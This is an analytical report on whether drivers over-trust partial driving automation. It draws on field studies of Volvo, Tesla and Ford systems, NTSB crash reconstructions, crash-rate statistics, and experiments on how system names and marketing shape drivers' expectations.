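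The nine drivers who had both updates provide far more data, and their distraction with Pilot Assist hardly grew. It was about twice as common as in manual driving from the start. These drivers differed from the others in more than their software, because the researchers had recruited people who drove at least 100 miles a week on highways and had trained them with more emphasis on the system's benefits. In the published version of the study, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (2025), Reagan and colleagues suggest that people who drive a lot on roads where the system works well may start multitasking sooner.

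The trial is fairly good evidence that many people are more distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, but much weaker evidence that the distraction builds up as trust grows.

### Autopilot drivers learned when the car would remind them

Drivers can also learn how long the car will let them look away. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, followed 14 first-time users of partial automation for a month as they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3. At the time, Autopilot monitored drivers' attention by measuring the turning force of their hands on the steering wheel. If it detected none for a while, it showed a silent visual reminder, then added sounds, and finally slowed the car and disabled Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

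The drivers received 3,858 reminders in 12,161 miles on Autopilot. Between the first and fourth weeks, the rate of initial reminders rose from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, but drivers let fewer escalate to sounds or beyond, and that rate fell from 4.2 to 1.5. Around the initial reminders, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points. Glances away from both the road and the display rose by 9 points, as did time spent on activities unrelated to driving. By the fourth week, drivers also took their hands off again about a second sooner after a reminder ended.

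These figures cover the reminders and the ten seconds before and after each one, so they do not show how attention changed over whole trips. They also overstate how often drivers had let go of the wheel, because drivers already had at least one hand on it in about half of the initial reminders. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts.

The drivers had clearly learned how the reminders worked. They may also have come to trust the steering more, but a driver can learn to anticipate the reminders without changing their mind about whether Autopilot will brake for a stopped lorry. In *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), IIHS president David Harkey says that people who are trained to think that attention means nudging the wheel will do exactly that.

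Some owners go further and knowingly misuse the system. Nordhoff and colleagues (2023) interviewed Tesla owners about Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, a more capable system that also requires supervision. According to Reagan and colleagues, the interviews revealed misuse that included defeating the sensors to avoid reminders to steer. Drivers who do this know they are supposed to pay attention. Interviews cannot show how common this misuse is.

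### Experienced owners and people with borrowed cars

A month may be too short to see how people behave once the novelty has worn off. Dunn and colleagues at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute therefore compared recordings of 30 people driving their own cars for about a year with recordings of 120 people driving borrowed cars for four weeks (*Understanding the Impact of Technology*, AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2019). All the cars could control speed and steering together.

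The owners' odds of doing a visual or manual secondary task were 80% higher with both functions on than without them. The borrowers, by contrast, were more likely to do secondary tasks while driving manually. Dunn and colleagues suggest that the borrowers were in a "novelty phase", still testing the system and not yet trusting it, whereas the owners had moved on to routine use and perhaps over-trust.

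This explanation is plausible, but the study did not follow anyone from one phase to the other. The owners had chosen to buy cars with these functions, so they may have trusted them more from the start. The borrowers had also received detailed training, while the owners had no formal instruction. Either difference could explain some of the gap. The novelty explanation also fits poorly with the nine Volvo drivers who were distracted for about a third of their Pilot Assist time in the first two weeks.

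Experience may also have some benefits. Klauer, Dunn and colleagues, in *Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies?*, found that drivers did more secondary tasks when partial automation was on, but those without experience of it spent longer on tasks involving the centre console or instrument panel than experienced drivers did. An experienced owner might therefore look away more often but more briefly.

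All of these cars are now several years old. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety notes that most earlier research covered the first versions of partial automation. It is working with Virginia Tech to study newer systems, which have better driver monitoring.

### When an update changes the car overnight

A software update can make a driver's experience out of date. If someone has driven 10,000 uneventful miles with the old version and 100 with the new one, the 100 miles alone are only enough to rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate higher than about one in 33 miles. Most of the older experience probably still applies, but the driver has no way of knowing which parts.

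The Volvo trial shows how little drivers may be told about updates. Dealers installed both updates during routine servicing, although the researchers hadn't asked for them, and the paperwork included little about what had changed. After the 2017 update, a researcher who knew the cars test-drove one and noticed that the automated steering now dropped out less often in places such as tunnels, curves and exits without lane lines.

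A software update that stops the steering from dropping out at every unmarked exit is an improvement, but it could also make over-trust more likely. Drivers lose regular reminders that the system has limits, while rarer failures may happen as often as before. An update can also lead to under-trust if an owner who gave up on an early version never learns that the new one is better.

The field studies don't settle how drivers respond to software updates. Drivers used Pilot Assist about as little after the 2017 update (3.0 hours in total) as before it (2.6 hours), even though it worked in more places. The drivers with both updates used it for 25.9 hours, but they also drove much more on highways and had different training. The Teslas in Mueller and colleagues' study went through 12 software versions, but the researchers did not examine the effects of the changes. A study designed to answer this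 would measure the same drivers' trust just before and just after an update, along with the change in the car's failure rate.

### Is growing inattention just sensible learning?

Drivers who pay less attention over time may be responding reasonably to experience. Someone who has gone 10,000 miles without a failure has good reason to think that failures are rarer than they had feared. Reagan and colleagues accept that, all else being equal, doing something else while the car keeps its lane and distance should be safer than doing it while steering by hand, but they add that nobody has yet demonstrated this.

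Some of the evidence supports this reading. The correctly informed drivers in Beggiato's simulator put the other task aside when the system was likely to perform poorly, as well-calibrated drivers would. In Dunn and colleagues' recordings, owners had 45 safety-critical events with automation on and 92 with it available but off, a difference that was not significant after adjusting for how much they drove in each mode. Secondary tasks had no significant effect on the rate of these events among either owners or borrowers. But with so few events, a real increase in risk could easily go undetected. Borrowers also had significantly more events per unit of driving with the automation on, perhaps because they were testing what it could do.

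Part of the trend may be unrelated to automation. In a study of driver workload, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2023) reports that drivers did more secondary tasks as they became familiar with the research vehicles, whether or not they were using the automation. It suggests that they were becoming more comfortable with multitasking in those cars. The Volvo data partly support this, since distraction in *manual* driving also rose over the month for the drivers with the original software and for those with both updates. Drivers who have learnt where the buttons are may use them more in any mode. However, the foundation's survey suggests that automation also plays a part, because drivers felt more comfortable using it without close monitoring as they gained experience.

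Three findings fit less well with the idea that drivers learn sensibly from experience. Trust settles after a few hours, long before a driver could know much about rare failures. Drivers forget the system's real limits as well as ones it never had. Part of what Autopilot drivers learned was how to avoid setting off the car's warnings, which is unrelated to whether the car will miss a hazard.

Even drivers who reason well from their own experience can, as a group, come to trust a system too much. In a hypothetical example, a system has one dangerous failure every 20,000 miles, and 100,000 owners each drive 4,000 miles a year with it on. After two years, about 67,000 of them have never seen a failure, so they conclude that failures are rare and start to pay less attention. In the third year, the fleet has about 20,000 dangerous failures, and about 13,400 of these happen to drivers who saw none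 in the first two years. Each driver has too little data to estimate the failure rate, but a manufacturer that recorded failures across the whole fleet would have known it within weeks.

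## What do crashes show about over-trust?

US investigators have named over-reliance on automation as a cause of several crashes since 2016. The drivers were clearly not paying attention to the road, but it is less clear what they believed about their cars. Crash records also cannot show how many other drivers behave the same way without crashing.

### Two BlueCruise crashes, second by second

BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation system, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped motorways, but they must keep watching the road, and a camera on the steering column checks where they look. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es in this hands-free mode hit stationary cars at night, killing three people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes in the US, reconstructed both crashes in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free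 Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026).

The driver in San Antonio, Texas, was a 44-year-old man who had bought the car new and driven it almost 12,000 miles. Police found no signs of intoxication. He was following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station. A Honda CR-V was stopped in his lane, probably with some of its lights on.

The board estimated that the driver in Philadelphia, a 23-year-old woman, had a blood alcohol level of 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, about twice the legal limit of 0.08. A blood test also found cannabis. She was driving at about 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit when she reached a Hyundai Elantra that had stopped behind a disabled Toyota Prius.

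| Time before impact | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| 29 to 26 s | Car tells the driver to look at the road (29 s) | Car tells the driver to look at the road (26 s) |
| 12 s | Honda comes into the line of sight | |
| 8 s | Second alert | |
| 5 s | | Elantra comes into the line of sight, unless the car ahead hides it |
| 5 to 0 s | Driver looks at screen 1.4 s, road 0.4 s, screen 1.6 s, road 0.4 s, screen 1.0 s, road 0.2 s | Camera system records gaze on the windscreen throughout |
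| 2 s | Cabin photo: upright, left eye apparently closed, right eye partly open | Cabin photo: eyes open, a phone-like object in her left hand |
| 0.4 s | | Sensors register a stationary vehicle, with a confidence of 0 out of 5 |
| 0.2 to 0 s | | System requests a collision warning |
| 0 s | Impact at 74.7 mph | Impact at 72.4 mph |

Neither driver braked or steered away, and neither did the cars.

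The monitoring system classed both drivers as attentive for the last five seconds before their crashes. Ford's software treated a driver as distracted only after he had looked away for five seconds in a row, and a 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the count. The NTSB estimated that the San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash. His final glimpses of the road were too short for him to see that the Honda was stopped. The NTSB cites a laboratory study in which people who saw brief clips of road scenes missed 57% of sudden, obvious hazards when only 1% of the scenes contained one.

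After the Philadelphia crash, investigators had a stand-in driver in another Mach-E look at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. The driver-monitoring system consistently recorded him as looking at the windscreen.

The drivers in two fatal Ford BlueCruise crashes seem to have done what the alerts required and then gone back to what they were doing. Three seconds after the Philadelphia alert, the car recorded the driver's eyes as back on the road, and the San Antonio driver at least glanced up after his second alert. Jalopnik's *Drivers Behind The Wheel Of Two Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes* describes both drivers as ignoring the warnings, which is a little too simple.

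### Did these drivers over-trust the car?

In March 2026 the board found that the San Antonio driver had failed to respond because of distraction "stemming from overreliance" on BlueCruise, and that the navigation system was the likely source of the distraction. It attributed the Philadelphia crash to alcohol impairment, possibly worsened by cannabis, and to distraction, likely from a phone. It again traced the distraction to overreliance, and also to misuse.

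The NTSB defines over-reliance as using automation without properly monitoring it, or in situations it was not designed for. Because this definition is based on behaviour, it covers both a driver who wrongly believes the car will stop and one who knows it might not and takes the chance.

Trust was probably involved in the San Antonio crash, because someone steering by hand could hardly look away for half of a 30-second stretch at 75 mph and stay in lane. The driver was relying on the car to steer, which it did well, and in practice also to deal with a stopped vehicle, which it could not do. This is the lack of specificity described earlier.

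The board thought the driver understood what BlueCruise could and could not do, but he may not have known about a limit that mattered in this crash. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control does not slow for a vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving, because Ford was worried about false alarms and needless sudden braking. The owner's manual doesn't mention this. It does say that emergency braking can detect stationary vehicles at any speed the car can reach, though it warns of poorer performance at night. Ford told investigators, however, that it would not expect the braking to activate in conditions like those of the crash. An owner who had read the whole manual could still have trusted the car too much at 75 mph.

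The alternating glances fit a man reading a map much better than a drowsy one, and investigators found no evidence of fatigue, though the photograph makes drowsiness possible.

The Philadelphia evidence for over-trust is weaker. The driver was drunk and holding a phone, which would be dangerous in any car. The board inferred over-reliance from the earlier alert and from the way she held the phone, which kept the system from detecting it, but drivers without any automation also hold phones up in that position so they can see the road beyond. The car's log also shows her eyes off the road at about 77 mph in the half-minute before she switched BlueCruise on. If those readings are right, her inattention began before the automation was on, but they may not be, since Ford set up the log to record gaze while BlueCruise was in use. She told police that the car had been in "auto drive" mode, which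 hints at a mistaken mental model but could just be a loose name for BlueCruise.

According to WDBO, board members at the hearing worried that people under the influence of alcohol or drugs seem to believe driver assistance can help them drive. That would be a serious form of over-trust, but two crashes, only one of which involved an impaired driver using the system, can't show how common it is.

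### What the board asked for and how Ford replied

The NTSB made six new recommendations. It asked Ford to make its monitoring system add up short glances away from the road and distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone. The cars allowed drivers to use BlueCruise with emergency braking switched off and to set the speed-limit assistant to 20 mph over the limit, so the NTSB also asked Ford to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is on and to restrict how far drivers can exceed the speed limit. In its other recommendations, it asked the government for monitoring requirements, crash recording, automatic crash notification and design guidelines.

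Ford replied that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", Skores reports in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*. The company said it would seriously consider the recommendations. Its reply is compatible with the board's findings, and in a way makes the problem of trust harder. These cars could drive into stopped vehicles without braking and without any part breaking, so a driver waiting for signs of a malfunction would have seen none.

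### Over-reliance in earlier investigations

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) first investigated a fatal crash involving partial automation after a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry in Williston, Florida, in 2016. Its later investigations included fatal crashes in Mountain View, California (2018) and Delray Beach, Florida (2019). In all three crashes, the NTSB found that the probable causes included drivers' inattention or distraction due to over-reliance on the automation.

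The evidence of over-trust differs from case to case. The Mountain View driver was playing a game on his phone, which the National Transportation Safety Board calls a clear example of intentional misuse. In the Florida crashes, the board inferred that the drivers were disengaged because they did not react to obvious hazards, although an attentive driver would have had time to. That inference is reasonable, but ordinary loss of vigilance could also explain why they did not react.

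In 2018, an automated Uber test vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the employee paid to supervise it looked at her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed her distraction, and also Uber's poor oversight of its operators and its failure to guard against automation complacency.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, reached a similar view of Autopilot when it closed a long investigation in April 2024, after a recall in which Tesla strengthened its driver monitoring. In many of the crashes it examined, the hazard was visible long enough for an attentive driver to respond. The agency described a gap between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. Crashes into visible hazards are good evidence that drivers were not watching, but only indirect evidence of what they expected.

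### When the driver has a foot on the accelerator

A crash with automation switched on does not by itself show over-trust. In June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 mph, went through the brick wall of a house and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police that he had the self-driving software on. *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that NTSB investigators concluded he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

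A driver who trusts a car too much fails to step in when he should. This driver did step in, but he pressed the accelerator, though he may have meant to brake. Anyone who had only his first statement would probably have classified it as a self-driving crash.

NHTSA's crash reporting rules would not separate the two kinds of case either, because they require a report whenever partial automation was in use within 30 seconds of a sufficiently serious crash. This is a sensible way to avoid missing cases, but the number of reports does not show how many crashes automation caused, let alone how many over-trust caused.

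### Do cars with partial automation crash less?

If drivers relied far too much on partial automation, cars with it might crash more often than similar cars without it. IIHS (2024) describes two studies that looked at whether they crashed more or less often, using Nissan Rogues from 2017–19 and BMWs from 2013–17.

The first came from the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), IIHS's sister organisation, which analyses insurance claims. Nissan Rogues with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other vehicles. Adding adaptive cruise control or the ProPILOT Assist partial automation system brought no further benefit. BMWs and Minis with the same two crash avoidance features had 13% fewer of these claims, and those that also had adaptive cruise control had 25% fewer. Partial automation again added no statistically significant benefit.

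Claims data include many low-speed bumps in places where few people use partial automation, which could hide a benefit on motorways. Jessica Cicchino of IIHS therefore studied police-reported crashes of the same models in 17 states from 2013 to 2022, including only the types that partial automation might prevent. At first she seemed to find an effect. Compared with Rogues that had no crash avoidance features, front-to-rear crash rates were 49% lower with collision warning and emergency braking, 54% lower with adaptive cruise control as well, and 62% lower with ProPILOT Assist. The rate with ProPILOT Assist was therefore about 17% lower than with adaptive cruise control.

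But the apparent benefit of ProPILOT Assist was the same on slower roads, where drivers have little reason to switch it on. Below 37 mph, its lane centring works only behind another vehicle. Something else about the cars or their owners had probably reduced the crashes. Better headlights may have been one reason, since Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have them and the differences in crashes were greatest in the dark. Cicchino found no significant effect for the BMWs, but she could examine only their lane-departure crashes, because the BMWs with partial automation also had a more advanced system for preventing front crashes.

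This is good evidence against a large safety benefit from these particular systems. It is much weaker evidence about over-trust, because neither study's data showed whether the automation was on when a car crashed. Suppose a group of cars would have 100 crashes if they were always driven by hand, ten of them during the driving for which their owners now use partial automation. If the system halved those ten, the total would fall to 95, and if over-reliance doubled them, it would rise to 110. Either change would be hard to distinguish from the effects of differences in headlights and owners, even though a doubling would mean that using the system was twice as dangerous as driving by hand. The two effects could also cancel out, with the system preventing some crashes and inattentive drivers causing others.

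The cars are also old. In 2024, IIHS president David Harkey compared partial automation to power windows and heated seats. But WTOP (2026) quotes him as saying that such systems "can also have a positive safety benefit", though he still worries about distraction. WTOP gives no figures to support his change of tone.

### Tesla's miles per crash

Tesla publishes a comparison that seems to avoid the main weakness of these studies. It reports miles driven per crash for Teslas with driver assistance on, Teslas driven without it, and US vehicles in general, and the assisted miles look much safer. The company knows which system was on, and it learns of crashes directly from its cars. NTSB found that Tesla learned of 83% of the incidents it has reported to NHTSA through data the cars transmitted.

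Comparing crash rates per mile with and without assistance can be misleading, because assisted and manual miles are driven on different mixes of roads. Suppose that cars crash once per million miles on motorways and four times per million on other roads, whether or not the assistance is on. If 90% of assisted miles are on motorways, the assisted crash rate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 per million miles. If only 30% of manual miles are on motorways, the manual rate is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.1. Assisted driving would look more than twice as safe as manual driving even though the assistance prevented no crashes. Comparing the rates separately for each type of road would remove most of this effect, but the assisted miles might still be easier, because drivers may take over when the traffic or the weather gets difficult.

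The comparison with US vehicles in general has further problems. The national figure includes teenagers and very old drivers, who crash more, and many older cars without emergency braking. Tesla has counted crashes in which an airbag or other restraint deployed, whereas a national figure based on police reports also includes milder ones. Comparing assisted with unassisted Teslas avoids the differences in cars and crash definitions, but not the differences in roads and possibly in drivers.

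Even a perfectly matched comparison of crash rates would measure the driver and the system together. Drivers could trust a very good system more than it deserved and still crash less often than they would driving manually, though they would crash even less often if they watched the road.

### Why crash files cannot give a rate of over-trust

Suppose that investigators examined 100 crashes with partial automation on and found that the driver had been looking away in 80 of them. To work out how much looking away raised the risk, they would also need to know how often drivers look away on trips without a crash, which the crash files don't show. If drivers look away for a third of the time, an hour of looking away is eight times as risky as an hour of watching the road. If they look away for 60% of the time, it is less than three times as risky, and if they look away for 80% of the time, the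 two are equally risky.

To find out how much of the risk comes from automation, researchers would need to know how often the same people look away when they drive by hand. To isolate over-trust, they would also need a record of what those people believed about the automation.

The files also miss some crashes. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when NTSB investigators called to ask about it. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents with partial automation to NHTSA, about 85% of the total, while Ford reported 35. More than half of new cars from the other large manufacturers can now steer and control their speed at the same time, so NTSB concluded that the database probably misses many crashes. Some of the gap between brands may reflect how the systems perform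 or how much people use them, but much of it probably reflects which cars notify their makers of crashes.

Crash investigators start with drivers who failed to respond, and Fridman and colleagues' Autopilot study with those who took over. Neither method detects a driver who looks at a phone for six seconds on an empty motorway and meets no hazard.

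## Do names and advertising change what drivers expect?

Crash records seldom show what a driver believed, but researchers can vary how they describe a system and ask people what they expect of it. People who have never used partial automation expect more of it when its name suggests that the car drives itself. In one experiment, a name and a sales pitch together also changed how people behaved on their first drive. The evidence about owners is weaker, and the effect of a name on crashes in real traffic is unknown.

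### What people infer from a name alone

Teoh (2020), in *What's in a name?*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,005 drivers by telephone in 2018. Each driver heard two names, chosen at random from those of five Level 2 systems: Autopilot, Traffic Jam Assist, Super Cruise, Driving Assistant Plus and ProPILOT Assist. Interviewers asked which activities would be safe while the system was on, without mentioning brands or describing the systems.

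For every activity, the share of people who thought it was safe was highest with the name Autopilot. IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) reports that 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with Autopilot, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names. With about 800 answers per name, the sampling error on that 15-point gap is roughly 5 points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Napping seemed acceptable to 6% with Autopilot and 3% with the others, though percentages this small are weak evidence.

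Names can also make people too cautious. Super Cruise was the only one of the five systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel, yet at least two-thirds of the people asked about it did not say that doing so was safe.

An earlier online survey by Abraham, Seppelt and colleagues (2017), in *What's in a Name*, may help explain that result. People associated names containing "Cruise" with lower levels of automation. Names containing "Assist" left them confused about whether the system was assisting the driver or the reverse. Drivers can also misunderstand technical terms. In *Drivers' Perceptions of Functionality Implied by Terms Used to Describe Automation*, drivers rated 13 common terms from 1 (the human is entirely responsible) to 7 (the vehicle is), and in several cases their ratings did not match the technical definitions.

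The American Automobile Association (AAA) found that 22% of Americans expected driver support systems with names like Autopilot, ProPILOT or Pilot Assist to drive without any supervision. The January 2023 survey had 949 qualifying respondents, according to Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars*. AAA did not ask a comparison group about the same systems under plainer names, so the figure is weak evidence that names mislead, though people often quote it that way. Some of the 22% might have expected the same of a system called Lane and Speed Support. Nearly one in ten drivers in the same survey believed they could buy a car that would drive itself while they slept.

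### Newer surveys and experiments

The largest recent survey, *What Does It Mean?* (Moss, Behailu and Jordan, 2026), was done for Britain's Department for Transport and covered 2,186 people aged 16 to 75 in March 2025. Most of them knew that a driver may not sleep, drink alcohol, use a hand-held phone or watch television with Autopilot, Co-pilot, Full Self-Driving or Full Self-Driving (Supervised) switched on. They were less sure about taking their hands off the wheel, and Autopilot produced the most wrong and uncertain answers to that question. Full Self-Driving produced the most wrong and uncertain answers about screens, phones, sleep and alcohol, more than Full Self-Driving (Supervised) did.

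This is broadly consistent with Teoh's findings seven years earlier in another country. But people in both surveys may have already heard of Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, so their answers may reflect news stories about Tesla as much as the words themselves. Random assignment does not solve this problem, because a famous name has the same reputation whichever participants are assigned to it.

Two smaller experiments used unfamiliar labels. Czupi and Shi (2025), in *Supporting Users' Understanding of Driving Automation Systems*, showed 37 employees of Germany's federal road research institute short videos of dashboard displays for seven systems. One group saw descriptive names such as "Assisted Mode", usually with written reminders of the driver's role. The other group saw names in the style of real marketing, such as "Ultimate Pilot", without reminders.

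The group with the descriptive names answered 73% of questions about their role correctly, compared with 50% in the other group. Scores on which activities the driver was allowed to do were closer (53% against 44%), and the difference could be due to chance. The reminders may explain much of the first group's advantage, since more than half of that group said they had relied on them. Only six of the 19 people with descriptive names could put all the names in order of automation, even though the names were designed to be clear. None of the 18 people in the other group could.

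In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable* (2025), Dorsch and Deroy had 478 people read guidelines online for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI. The label did not significantly change how they judged specific scenarios. This may be because "trustworthy" is only praise, whereas "Autopilot" suggests that the machine has taken over the pilot's job.

### One Cadillac under two names

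In the most informative experiment, Singer and Jenness (2020, *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*) recruited 90 drivers around Washington, DC, who had never used partial automation. All of them drove the same 2018 Cadillac CT6 with Super Cruise, its logos covered. Half learned about the system under the invented name DriveAssist, from material that stressed its limits and the driver's responsibility. The other half learned about it under the invented name AutonoDrive, from material that stressed what it could do and how much work it would save.

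Both versions contained the same safety information and nothing false, but they differed in presentation. A photograph in the DriveAssist booklet showed a driver with hands resting near the wheel, while the AutonoDrive booklet showed a smiling driver with hands behind the head. The narrator of the AutonoDrive video was energetic but read the section on limitations quickly and in a flat voice. Some participants got a live demonstration instead, and for AutonoDrive the demonstrator dramatically raised his hands from the wheel and vouched for the system's reliability.

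After this training, 88 of the 90 participants correctly said that they had to watch the road at all times. But the AutonoDrive group was significantly more confident in the car's abilities in 7 of 18 situations involving speed and lane control, including some that the system could not handle, such as slowing for a tollbooth. This group was also more confident in all eight situations where the car might have to avoid a collision, such as when a deer was walking towards the lane.

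They also said they were more willing to hold phone conversations, eat and drive faster than usual with the system on. These answers are the experiment's closest measure of willingness to look away, because on the road the researchers analysed what drivers did with their hands and feet rather than where they looked.

| Result | DriveAssist | AutonoDrive |
|---|---|---|
| After the drive, knew that the system does not respond to vehicles at the sides | 84% | 44% |
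| After the drive, knew that it does not respond to vehicles behind | 89% | 69% |
| Time with both hands away from the wheel | 77% | 88% |
| Time with feet away from the pedals | 54% | 70% |
| Thought the name made the system sound more capable than it was | 11% | 42% |

About half an hour of driving did not correct the AutonoDrive group's expectations. The number of significant differences between the groups on collision avoidance fell from eight to three, but mainly because the DriveAssist group became more confident. The share of DriveAssist drivers who wrongly thought the car would slow down for a tight curve if they had set the speed too high rose from 27% to 62%. The drive covered 31 miles of quiet motorway in dry daylight and did not test most of the drivers' beliefs about the system's limits. In Beggiato's simulator study, by contrast, drivers who had read a flattering description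 encountered the problems it had left out, and their trust fell.

Singer and Jenness suggest that branding may influence people even when they recognise it as misleading, since 42% of the AutonoDrive group thought the name overstated what the system could do. This is possible, but the study compared whole groups, so the people who thought the name was overstated may have been the ones who did not overestimate the car.

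It is also impossible to say how much the name itself contributed, because Singer and Jenness changed the name, wording, pictures and tone of voice together, a limitation they acknowledge. The experiment is good evidence that presentation matters when the facts stay the same, but only weak evidence about the effect of the word "AutonoDrive".

### From a name to a crash

After the Williston crash, NTSB board member Christopher Hart worried that drivers might take the name "autopilot" to mean that they need not pay attention. A name can cause a crash in this way only if it changes what a driver believes, the belief changes how the driver behaves, and the behaviour makes a crash more likely.

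There is fairly good evidence that names change what drivers expect, at least among people new to these systems. When Teoh varied only the system's name, respondents' answers changed.

The Cadillac experiment gives some support to the second step, because the group with higher expectations also kept their hands and feet further from the controls. But Super Cruise allows drivers to take their hands off the wheel, so this was a sign of confidence, not misuse. Some of it may also have been imitation, since a person who has just watched a demonstrator lift his hands off the wheel might do the same without having formed any view of what the system can do.

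The researchers also measured how quickly drivers took the wheel when the system unexpectedly handed back control near the end of its mapped road. Among AutonoDrive drivers, 23% took more than five seconds, compared with 6% of the other group. But the difference was not statistically significant at the four-second limit the researchers used to separate prompt from slow responses. An experimenter in the passenger seat also told some slow drivers to take over, and others may have been waiting for that instruction.

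A German simulator study by Körber and colleagues, which Singer and Jenness summarise, comes closest to covering all three steps. Drivers read introductory material designed to raise or lower their trust in a Level 3 system. Those who read the trust-raising version looked away from the road for longer, were less likely to intervene when the car's behaviour was questionable, and more likely to crash when it suddenly handed back control. But Level 3 systems allow drivers to look away, and the researchers changed the introduction rather than the system's name.

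Even if names cause crashes, the effect would be hard to find in crash data. In an invented example, 33 out of 100 drivers think it is safe to look away under a plain name, and 48 out of 100 think so under a more ambitious one. Those who think it is safe spend 20% of their driving time looking away, and the others spend 10%. The average time spent looking away then rises from 13.3% to 14.8%. If a crash is three times as likely while the driver is looking away, the more ambitious name raises the crash rate by about 2.4%.

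Researchers would need records of nearly 30,000 crashes under each name, from otherwise similar cars and drivers, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2.4% increase in crashes. An increase of that size would still matter in a fleet of millions, so the lack of crash evidence is not a reason to think names are harmless.

### Does the name still matter to owners?

Tesla objected that IIHS's survey did not represent owners or people with experience of Autopilot. The company said that if the institute opposed the name, "presumably they are equally opposed to the name 'Automobile'". Tesla added that it gives owners clear guidance and instructions in the car, and that it locks out inattentive drivers.

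The comparison with "automobile" is unconvincing because people already know that automobiles need drivers, while many of the survey's respondents had to guess what Autopilot did. The objection about owners is stronger. Few of Teoh's respondents had driven a car with a Level 2 system, so the survey mostly measured first impressions.

The names don't explain the differences between owners of different brands very well. In Mueller and colleagues' survey, Super Cruise users were more likely than Autopilot users to be comfortable not watching the road. If the name were the main influence, they should have been much less likely to be. Owners seem to learn more about what they can get away with from using a hands-free system than from the word "Cruise". The two groups also differed in other ways, so this comparison cannot rule out a smaller effect of the name.

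Owning a Tesla does not guarantee a better understanding of automation in general, either. In a test by the market research company J.D. Power, 37% of drivers correctly understood what an autonomous car can do, compared with 32% of Tesla owners, Streetsblog (2021) reports. However, an opinion article on Streetsblog (2021) argues that the question was badly formed and that J.D. Power counted a wrong answer as right. A five-point difference on a disputed question is weak evidence about Tesla owners.

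People who feel well informed seem to be at particular risk of misunderstanding the technology. Drivers who told J.D. Power that they knew "a great deal" about autonomous vehicles were less likely to answer correctly. Moss and colleagues likewise found that people who said they knew a great deal or a fair amount about cars that drive themselves overestimated current systems most often. Most drivers who had used a particular assistance feature thought they understood it, but this did not extend to a broader understanding of the technology or their own responsibility.

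A name might also affect who buys the car. Someone who wants to read e-mail on the way to work may be more attracted to "Full Self-Driving" than to "Driving Assistant Plus". Such a buyer would have high expectations before buying the car, and researchers could not tell from a survey of owners whether the name had created those expectations or only attracted buyers who already had them.

### Autonowashing

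Liza Dixon, a researcher in human-machine interaction, introduced the term "autonowashing" in a 2020 paper, by analogy with "greenwashing", where companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly their products are. Gizmodo quotes her describing autonowashing as the gap between how media and marketing present vehicle automation and its "actual technical capabilities and human supervision needs". According to The Next Web (2020), Dixon argues that enthusiasm for autonomous vehicles is damaging road safety, one of their main selling points.

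Nissan contradicted itself when promoting ProPILOT. Its chairman, Carlos Ghosn, repeatedly called the system autonomous in a speech at the CES technology show. In July 2017, Nissan officials told journalists that it was a Level 2 "assist" technology and not self-driving. Mobility Engineering's *Time for Standard Naming of Safety Features* reports that marketing executives called it autonomous again weeks later, at the launch of the new Leaf. A different name would not have helped here, because the executives were overstating what the car could do.

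Tesla went further in a 2016 video of a car driving from a house to an office car park. The company stated on screen that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons and was doing nothing. Its head of Autopilot software later testified that the video was partly staged and did not show what customers' cars could do at the time.

Claims about what a system will do in the future are harder to judge. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has often predicted that Full Self-Driving would eventually drive without human oversight. This promise of improvement could add to users' confusion (Fortune, 2020). A buyer who has heard that the car will soon drive itself might reasonably wonder, after an update, whether it now can.

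Smith (2025), in *"Self-Driving" Means Self-Driving*, documents a broad consensus among developers, including Tesla, and regulators that "self-driving" refers only to a system whose user does not need to pay attention.

Teoh isolated the effect of a system's name on beliefs, but nobody has done the same for the effect of an executive's speech or a television advertisement on how drivers behave. The Cadillac experiment comes closest, because its booklets drew on Cadillac's own guide and marketing brochure. It suggests that advertisers can raise expectations without saying anything untrue, by showing a relaxed driver and covering the warnings only briefly. Robertson (2024) discusses autonowashing as "deceptive automation" in a law review article, but deception is difficult to prove when no statement is false.

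### California's case against Tesla

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) brought accusations against Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state over wording on the company's website. From May 2021, the site used the labels "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". It also said the system was designed to make short and long trips with no action required from the person in the driver's seat, which the cars could not do.

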